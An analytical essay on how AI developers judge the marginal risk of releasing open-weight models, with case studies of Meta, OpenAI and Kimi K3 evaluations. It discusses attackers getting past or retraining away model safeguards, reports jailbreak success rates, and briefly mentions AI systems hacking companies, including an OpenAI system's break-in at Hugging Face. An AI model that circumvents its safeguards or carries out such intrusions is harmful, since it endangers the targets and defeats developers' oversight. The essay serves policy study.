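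Meta never specified how long a model must remain unmatched. "Would not occur" could mean "would never occur" or "would not occur yet." The law usually treats hastening a death as causing it, so poisoning someone who was already dying still counts as killing them. On that view, a release that makes an attack possible six months early is a cause of any attack in those six months. If Meta instead asked whether the attack would happen within five years, hardly any model would be unique, because rivals nearly always catch up in that time.

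A model released when something at least as capable is already available can't be unique unless it has some particular strength that the better model lacks. Meta published its open-weight model Muse Spark Open in October 2026, after two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) places it behind both. Under the 2025 wording, Muse Spark Open could hardly have been critical for any ability it shares with those two.

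One company can be both a leader and a follower. A few days earlier, Meta had announced Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert ranks behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. If Meta published its weights, Muse Wonder would probably be the best open-weight model, and only closed models would match or beat it. Whether it counted as unique would then depend on whether a closed model is a real substitute for an open one.

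### What counts as an equal

Defenders of marginal risk accept that a substitute must be as free of safeguards as the new model, and closed models often aren't. A weaker open model can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one. Suppose a closed model would complete an attack in seven out of ten attempts if it had no safeguards, but its safeguards stop 99 attempts in every 100. The attacker succeeds 0.7 per cent of the time. An open model without safeguards that completes the attack in one attempt out of ten succeeds about 14 times as often. The closed model becomes the better tool only if more than one attempt in seven gets past its safeguards. This can happen if an attacker finds a reliable way round them and uses it repeatedly until the developer notices.

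Price can also matter, since Meta allowed an outcome to count as net new if nobody could yet achieve it at the stated cost. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with either of two closed Claude models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Claude run. But V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack, and extra attempts don't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step. AISI based its estimates on advertised prices, so the cost of running a downloaded copy may differ.

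The critics' premise also treats human experts as substitutes for a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not treat them this way in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It can cross the threshold even though these specialists exist, because the danger is that a team no longer has to recruit one.

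An older open-weight model is a full substitute for a new one of the same ability, because nobody can monitor or withdraw either. To decide whether a model is unique, a developer has to establish what a particular kind of attacker could get hold of.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made the model available on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published joint findings on the model's hacking ability.

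*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

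| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher than Kimi K3 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models but ahead of the other open ones. The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For an attacker without special access, the gap could therefore have been much smaller than the one in the table, or Kimi K3 could even have been ahead.

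According to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released models, all closed, had already completed the network attack. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. The release may have given outsiders their first chance to run a model this capable without supervision. Compared only with unguarded models, Kimi K3 had a fair claim to be unique.

Kimi K3 might still not have been critical. The simulated network had no active defenders and included a deliberately built attack route, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluators also gave the model its initial access. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions, while Meta's scenario required a break-in at a company with state-of-the-art protection. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence, compatible with a true success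 rate anywhere from below 1 to above 40 per cent. These are reasons to think that Kimi K3 was not capable enough, but they don't show that a comparable model elsewhere had made it harmless.

People could already use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's servers, with weak safeguards, so publishing the weights made less difference than it would have for a closely guarded model.

### How long a lead lasts

Several groups estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, usually by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score.

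AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure in October with a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also tracks general ability, and estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the most recent estimates, for 3 December.

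| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 3 months |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 6 months |

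These figures suggest that if a company published the weights of a leading closed model, other open-weight models would take about three to seven months to match it. During that time, the critics would be wrong that an attacker can always find an unguarded substitute. Their premise would still hold for nearly every other open-weight release, since most trail a better open model.

A model's general score may be a poor guide to a particular danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models overall, but Moonshot reduced its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). An attacker who wanted the open-weight model closest to a leading closed model might therefore have to use a different one. None of these estimates measures help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from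 its hacking tests.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much ability separates the two models. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February 2026 and earlier, before the jumps in ability that April. AISI does not take its result as evidence that open models will repeat those jumps as quickly. In its earlier tests, AISI found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Lee and Barry's estimate is longer, but they used a different index, so the gap has not necessarily widened again.

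The comparisons measure the gap from the date of public release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the technical gap longer. But an attacker can't use a model that its developer has kept private, so the public release date is better for judging substitutes.

### A baseline that rises with every release

In the two-fires case, each release changes nothing if the other has already happened. A different problem arises when each release makes a small difference and the next developer counts that difference as part of the background.

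Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by two percentage points. The rule forbids a release that raises it by three points or more.

| Release | Success rate afterwards | Added to the latest baseline | Added to the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
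| Second | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 9% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |

If each developer compares its model with the world as it stands, no release ever reaches the threshold, and the success rate rises elevenfold. If every developer instead compares its model with the original success rate of 1 per cent, the second release crosses the threshold and the rate stops rising at 3 per cent.

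However, the fixed baseline awkwardly allows the first model and forbids the second, even though both add the same amount, because the first developer uses up most of the permitted increase just by being early. The moving baseline, by contrast, can allow too much, since a developer whose next model would add four points could instead release two models that add two points each and stay below the threshold both times.

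The drift would also affect Meta's high class, because the control group in an uplift study could use existing AI models. Every study in the example would have found an uplift of two points, so if Meta had set "significant uplift" at three, it could have released all five models. Safeguards could drift in the same way, because Meta chose them partly based on the mitigations already applied to similar models.

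The measured uplift also depends on which existing models the control group gets. If its members use closed models with the safeguards on, those models will refuse many of their requests, and the new model will show a large uplift. Switching the safeguards off would help the control group and shrink the uplift. Meta didn't specify which models the control group would get or whether their safeguards would be on. For an open-weight release, the sensible control group would have the open models already in circulation and closed models as the public gets them, since that is what an attacker would have.

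A developer can avoid the drift by fixing the date of the models it compares against. In the threshold for novel weapons described above, Anthropic compares what a team could do with its model to what the team could do in a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023".

### When a rival releases first

A developer can relax its safeguards in response to a rival without changing its threshold. The three largest closed developers have each kept some freedom to do this.

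OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

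Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. To judge overall risk, OpenAI has to estimate how much its own change would add, which brings marginal risk back in. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a low bar, because the least careful developer sets it. Even so, it would be hard to meet with an open-weight release, because OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards were still stronger than the rival's after people had tried to train them away.

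Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version, in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the others would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

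Anthropic no longer needs an exception for a rival's release, because its policy already takes rivals' conduct into account. But it has attached conditions to arguments from marginal risk. These apply when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others would create risk anyway. In its published risk report, Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in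 absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

Anthropic's policy is stricter when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, delaying if necessary. If at least one competitor is close to having such a model and is careless about the risk, Anthropic has not promised to delay, though it says it would strongly consider doing so.

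Google DeepMind set a looser condition. In its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, it wrote that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly, and that whether it adopts the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The passage doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce a change or to remain more protective than its rivals.

### Delay and coordination

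Defenders of marginal risk have a strong objection to a fixed baseline. Suppose that, after the five releases in the example, a sixth developer finishes a model identical to the fifth. Publishing it would leave the success rate at 11 per cent, but a rule tied to the original baseline would still forbid it, because 11 per cent is ten points above that baseline. As open models improve, such a rule would forbid more and more releases that leave the success rate unchanged, until a developer could hardly publish anything useful.

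The critics can answer that a comparable model often doesn't exist yet, so delay can prevent harm. Suppose releasing a model would add one percentage point a month to the chance of a serious attack, and a rival will release an equally capable model in five months. Withholding the first model until then would avoid about five percentage points of risk. If defenders use those months to fix the flaws the model would have exploited, an attack will also be less likely to succeed after the rival's release. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed systems.

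Another answer is coordination. Each developer measures its release against a background made up largely of other developers' releases. If A and B each publish because they expect the other to, each company's expectation makes the other's come true. Parfit's group test fits this case well, since both companies can still hold back. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices like these, including whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". It proposes principles for legislation, which could bind rivals who would not hold back voluntarily.

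On the day the essay appeared, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Unless others join, a pause by one leading company delays a capability only by the length of that company's lead. But the pause shows that a developer need not treat its competitors' next releases as a reason to release its own.

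Coordination is much harder for open weights, because one developer's release is enough to undo everyone else's restraint. It is also harder for abilities that many developers can reach than for those at the frontier, where far fewer developers would have to agree. Lambert counts more than 20 open-weight models from Chinese companies that were better than the best Western ones before October 2026. An agreement among a few American companies would not have prevented the release of models that capable.

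Neither answer works for a sixth model identical to the fifth. The fifth is already on people's computers, so withholding the sixth delays nothing, and no agreement can recall the fifth. A release rule could account for this by judging a leader's model against a fixed baseline while letting a follower cite open weights already in circulation. The follower would have to show that the older model is a full substitute for its own. The rule would also need to cap the cumulative increase, because otherwise each developer whose model is slightly better than the last one could pass as a follower.

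## How real open-weight release decisions turned out

OpenAI and Meta have both had to apply their thresholds to models whose weights they were considering publishing. A threshold binds a decision if the developer would have decided differently without it. Otherwise, the developer tests the model, finds it below the threshold and releases it as planned. Outsiders can't see what a company would have done without its threshold, but they can look for clues, such as a test result above the threshold, a delay or an expensive change of plan.

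### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, two months after publishing its framework, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Version 1.1 of the framework was in force, so Meta had promised not to release a model in the high-risk class.

Meta described its tests in the model card, the document it published with the weights. For chemical and biological weapons, it used expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase an attacker's abilities, but it published neither the scores nor a conclusion. For hacking, it compared Llama 4 with "peer models" on challenges drawn from its threat modelling, and concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable a catastrophe. It didn't name the peer models or say what score would have changed its conclusion, and it assigned neither Llama 4 model to a risk class.

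The test results were supposed to justify Meta's release of the models. A reader who concludes that Meta presumably rated them moderate, because it released them, is instead using the release as evidence that they passed.

The framework may not have applied to Scout and Maverick, because it covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, and these two trailed the best closed models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark answers. If they were right, the models were weaker than their scores suggested and even further from any threshold.

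Nothing Meta published suggests that the threshold affected this decision. The company had called open sourcing essential two months earlier, and it had little reason to think the model it released was dangerous.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI published much more about gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, both released on 5 August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the company could not take the weights back.

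The rule in force was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches its high threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. That baseline predates ChatGPT, so a rival's release can't change it.

OpenAI first found that the larger gpt-oss model, as released, was below the high threshold. But an attacker could retrain it, so OpenAI's researchers retrained it themselves, imitating one with considerable skill and computing power. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared these versions with open and closed models.

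The retrained versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the high threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological ability available to the public. But on most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without any retraining. This comparison tends to overstate what gpt-oss added, since an attacker could retrain the other models too.

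OpenAI therefore had two arguments for release. Even a hostile expert could not push the model over a fixed threshold, and the model added little to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision. They don't say what OpenAI would have done if only one argument had held, for example if the retrained model had crossed the threshold but a Chinese open model had crossed it first.

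Falling short of o3 put gpt-oss below the threshold, but perhaps only slightly. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The tests of gpt-oss also measured what OpenAI's researchers could get out of the model in 2025, while attackers can keep working on the same weights with later methods.

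The threshold did not block gpt-oss, but it seems to have influenced how OpenAI prepared the release. The company delayed the release, retrained the model as an attacker might, and had outside experts review the method. It would have had less reason to do this retraining without a threshold that a retrained model could cross.

### Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, one day after publishing version 2 of its framework. It made the model available in its own AI assistant but did not release the weights.

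In its safety report of 28 April, Meta rated Muse Spark separately in each of the three risk areas, before and after safeguards. It compared most results with those of three closed models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark was well behind in hacking. It solved 65 per cent of Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, while Opus 4.6 had solved 93 per cent of a nearly identical set. Meta rated Muse Spark moderate or lower for hacking and for loss of control.

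By contrast, Meta rated the model high for chemistry and biology because it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially contribute to one of the company's threat scenarios. Meta had tested general scientific ability, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and then more dangerous abilities that could remove a bottleneck for someone trying to make a weapon.

For the bottleneck tests, Meta published a comparison with three open models, which it did not name:

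| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A, which anyone could already download, did at least as well as Muse Spark on two of the three tests, beating it on biological threats and equalling it on operational execution. Meta still put Muse Spark in the high class and did not use the open model as a reason to lower the rating.

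Meta then applied three kinds of safeguard: the model refuses dangerous requests, the system detects and deters users who keep trying, and Meta monitors accounts over longer periods for signs of a serious threat. On BioTIER, the test of refusals on biological weapons, the deployed system scored 98 per cent, above the framework's illustrative 80 per cent. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives the same findings for another version of the model, also as a chat product.

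Two of these safeguards work only while Meta runs the model, and people who have the weights can train away the third. The finding of moderate risk therefore applied to Muse Spark inside Meta AI and did not automatically apply to a downloadable version.

Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" a day before launching a model it would rate high. This timing makes it harder to tell whether the rule guided the release decision or Meta wrote the rule with that decision in mind.

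### Why Meta kept the weights closed

Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, gave risk as the reason. "It actually triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training," he told Bloomberg, "particularly around bio risk" (telecomlive.in, *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*). He added that several other risks were elevated and that rival laboratories were running into the same problem. By this account, Meta had found risks it could not safely contain in an open release.

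If Wang is right, a threshold kept a leading developer's weights off the internet, which critics of the 2025 rule doubted would happen. The safety report supports part of his account by documenting the high rating and safeguards that depend on hosting. But the report justifies releasing Muse Spark inside Meta AI, so the evidence for why the weights were withheld is mostly Wang's own account.

Meta also had commercial reasons. Fortune (2025) noted that publishing a powerful model lets rivals copy it, adapt it or turn it into a commodity, which is why most leading companies keep theirs private. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that this mattered less to Meta because it did not depend on selling access to models. But Meta later had more to protect. It had since spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, Wang's former company, and offered new researchers pay packages worth hundreds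 of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*.

Meta had also begun to back away from open weights before it had Muse Spark's results. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* took this as preparation for making Meta's most advanced systems much less open. But on the day Muse Spark launched, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). So Meta had not given up on open weights in general, which makes it more plausible that it kept Muse Spark's weights closed for a reason specific to that model.

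The commercial and safety explanations are compatible, because a company that already has reasons to keep a model closed will find it easy to follow a rule that requires the same. The threshold probably did affect the safeguards, which Meta had to build and validate before the launch. It is less certain that the threshold also affected the decision on weights, because Meta might have kept them closed anyway.

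### Muse Spark 1.1

On 9 July 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in its own products and through an API, but kept the weights closed. The API let outside developers connect the model to tools and write their own instructions for it. Meta based its assessment on the API because that was the broadest kind of access.

Version 2 still applied. Meta kept the high rating for chemistry and biology and found that, without safeguards, it could no longer rule out a high rating for hacking either. The scores, in per cent, show why this was a cautious decision:

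| Hacking test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| CyberGym | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| CyScenarioBench | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| ExploitGym | Not given | 0.8 | 14.8 | Not given |

Muse Spark 1.1 nearly matched its competitors on Cybench, a set of self-contained puzzles. On the two hardest tests, it succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Meta still decided that the improvement over its own earlier model was enough to require new safeguards. If it had compared the model only with competitors, it could easily have called the added risk negligible.

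Meta describes this result inconsistently. In one part of the report it writes that it "cannot rule out" that the model reaches the threshold for hacking, and in another that the model demonstrated the relevant capabilities. The consequence was the same either way, because version 2 required Meta to act even if it was unsure whether the model reached the threshold.

Meta extended its monitoring to the API and trained Muse Spark 1.1 to resist misuse. In one test of requests for help with cyberattacks, attackers got past the model's defences 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 42.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. After safeguards, Meta rated the model moderate or lower in every area.

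The threshold clearly affected safeguards in this case, but it had no visible effect on open-weight release because Meta wasn't proposing to publish the weights.

### Zuckerberg's case for opening weights

Meta changed direction a month later, when Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, that the company would soon resume releasing open-source models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the releases would include the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model on the market.

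Zuckerberg's main argument is that wide access to powerful models keeps power balanced. One person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone has one, defenders can use it to find and fix the flaws first. He also argues that defenders get more out of the same model because they have more computing power than criminals. He had made much the same argument in 2024, when he wrote that open source would be safer as long as everyone had access to similar generations of models.

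Hugging Face recently used an open-weight model to respond to a break-in by an OpenAI system. GDN Online reports that the company had to use a Chinese model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. A developer's safeguards can therefore hinder people trying to stop an attack, and a threshold based only on misuse would not account for that.

The argument is much weaker for biology, because human immune systems can't be patched like software. Zuckerberg treats biological risks differently from hacking. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants governments to control physical materials and approve new treatments faster, and he says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy".

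By then, a developer that had published weights could only adjust its next release. The better treatments and tighter controls that Zuckerberg proposes would help, but a developer has to base its decision on the defences that exist when it releases the weights.

He also argues that American companies should have the best open models in the world, and that delaying releases by even a month could let foreign laboratories take the lead. But he allows that if American companies are more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks may be safer. This is close to the distinction between leaders and followers.

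Critics were unpersuaded. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models, including Meta's, hacking other companies. He questioned whether Meta, or anyone, could control more advanced systems. Nolan suggests that Meta may have changed course to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If so, commercial motives could have favoured closed weights in April and open weights in August.

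Zuckerberg did add one check. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. Under version 2, Meta's executives had made the release decisions.

Meta released one open-weight model family, Muse Glimmer, on the day of the essay. The models are small enough to run on a laptop, and Meta trained them by distillation, which means they learned from the output of a larger model, Muse Spark. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card for one of them, Meta rates chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. It gives the same rating for hacking and loss of control but marks both as "inferred", which suggests that it did not run the full set of tests in those areas.

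### Muse Spark Open

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, when it already had two stronger models. It had launched one, Muse Spark 1.3, in early September without saying whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It wanted to keep the other, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang cited security and performance.

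Meta wrote in the announcement that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights raised their own considerations. The results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and the model met the release thresholds of Meta's newest framework. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon.

The announcement gives no risk class before or after safeguards, so both have to be inferred. The class before safeguards was probably high for chemistry and biology, and perhaps for hacking. Muse Spark 1.2 succeeded a model that Meta had rated that way, and new versions seldom lose abilities unless a developer removes them on purpose. If the new framework uses the same condition as version 2, the class after safeguards must have been moderate or lower.

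So the decision depends on the safeguards, especially on whether they survive retraining. The announcement mentions no test against attackers who retrain the model, although version 2 had committed Meta to considering such attackers. Meta also made retraining easy. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the tools for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that accompanied the release. These tools are useful to attackers as well as developers.

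Several explanations could reconcile the likely high rating with the release:

- Meta retrained the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and found that it stayed below the threshold.
- Meta weakened the model's dangerous abilities as well as its willingness to use them.
- Meta accepted refusals as a sufficient safeguard even though users could remove them.
- The new framework sets a higher threshold than version 2.

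The threshold would have been a real constraint on open release under either of the first two explanations, but a very weak one under the third, because nearly any developer can train a model to refuse. The announcement is compatible with all four explanations.

Meta also didn't justify the release by pointing to comparable open models. It could have argued that people who wanted to misuse Muse Spark Open could already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, both stronger overall. Zuckerberg mentioned foreign models in August, but as competitors for American models to beat, not as proof that another release would add little risk.

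That safety argument would have had a weakness. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The equipment is expensive, but a small group could buy it and avoid relying on a cloud company that might notice their activity. If the older models need a data centre, they are not full substitutes for an attacker who wants privacy.

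The order of events suggests that the threshold did not decide whether Meta would release the model's weights. In August, Meta promised to release them in the "coming weeks", and in October it announced that the model had passed. Meta may have tested the model before making the promise, and the extra safety training may explain why the release took nine weeks. But a company that has already promised a release has a strong reason to find that the model qualifies. The board's review might have counteracted that pressure, though the October announcement doesn't mention it.

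The decision is now irreversible, regardless of later findings. Other organisations quickly began distributing copies of the model in other formats, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* on Hugging Face.

### What the uniqueness test would have concluded

Probably none of these models would have been critical under the 2025 wording. The verdicts below are inferences from the published comparisons, since neither company has published a uniqueness assessment of its model.

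| Model | Probable result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Not critical | Stronger closed models and comparable open ones were available |
| gpt-oss | Not critical | Existing open models came close on most biological tests, even after OpenAI retrained gpt-oss |
| Muse Spark | Not critical | An open model equalled or beat it on two of three bottleneck tests |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Not critical | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were far better at hacking, and the open model was still available for biology |
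| Muse Spark Open | Not critical | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were already available and stronger overall |

Muse Spark is the least certain of the five. It scored 13 points higher than model A on chemical threats, so Meta could have argued that it uniquely enabled a chemical scenario. That argument holds only if the difference in scores is enough to turn a failed attack into a successful one, and there is no published evidence that it is. For Muse Spark 1.1, much depends on whether the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would stop an attacker. If they would, neither model is a real substitute for Muse Spark 1.1, but its near-zero scores on the hardest tests would still count against a critical rating.

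The five negative results fit the critics' prediction, but they don't show that the critics' boldest claim, that no model could ever be critical, is true. All five models trailed others in the relevant dangerous abilities, and such models are supposed to fail a uniqueness test. A fair test of the claim would need a model with a clear lead, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview when it appeared in April 2026, and a developer willing to consider publishing its weights.

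The high class matters more here, because it controlled release in 2025. Meta's 2025 definition allowed the control group in an uplift study to use model A. If it had, Muse Spark would probably have given little extra help with biology, and Meta could have rated Muse Spark moderate and published the weights in April 2026. Under Version 2, Meta rated the same model high, because the rating depended on what the model could contribute and Meta had to act when it could not rule out the danger.

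A defender of marginal risk could answer that the higher rating achieved little because model A was already online. An attacker interested in biology lost almost nothing when Meta withheld Muse Spark, while researchers and businesses waited six months for an open Muse model of that size. The objection is good if model A was as easy to use as Muse Spark and as useful outside Meta's three tests. Meta didn't name model A, so nobody outside the company can check whether it was.
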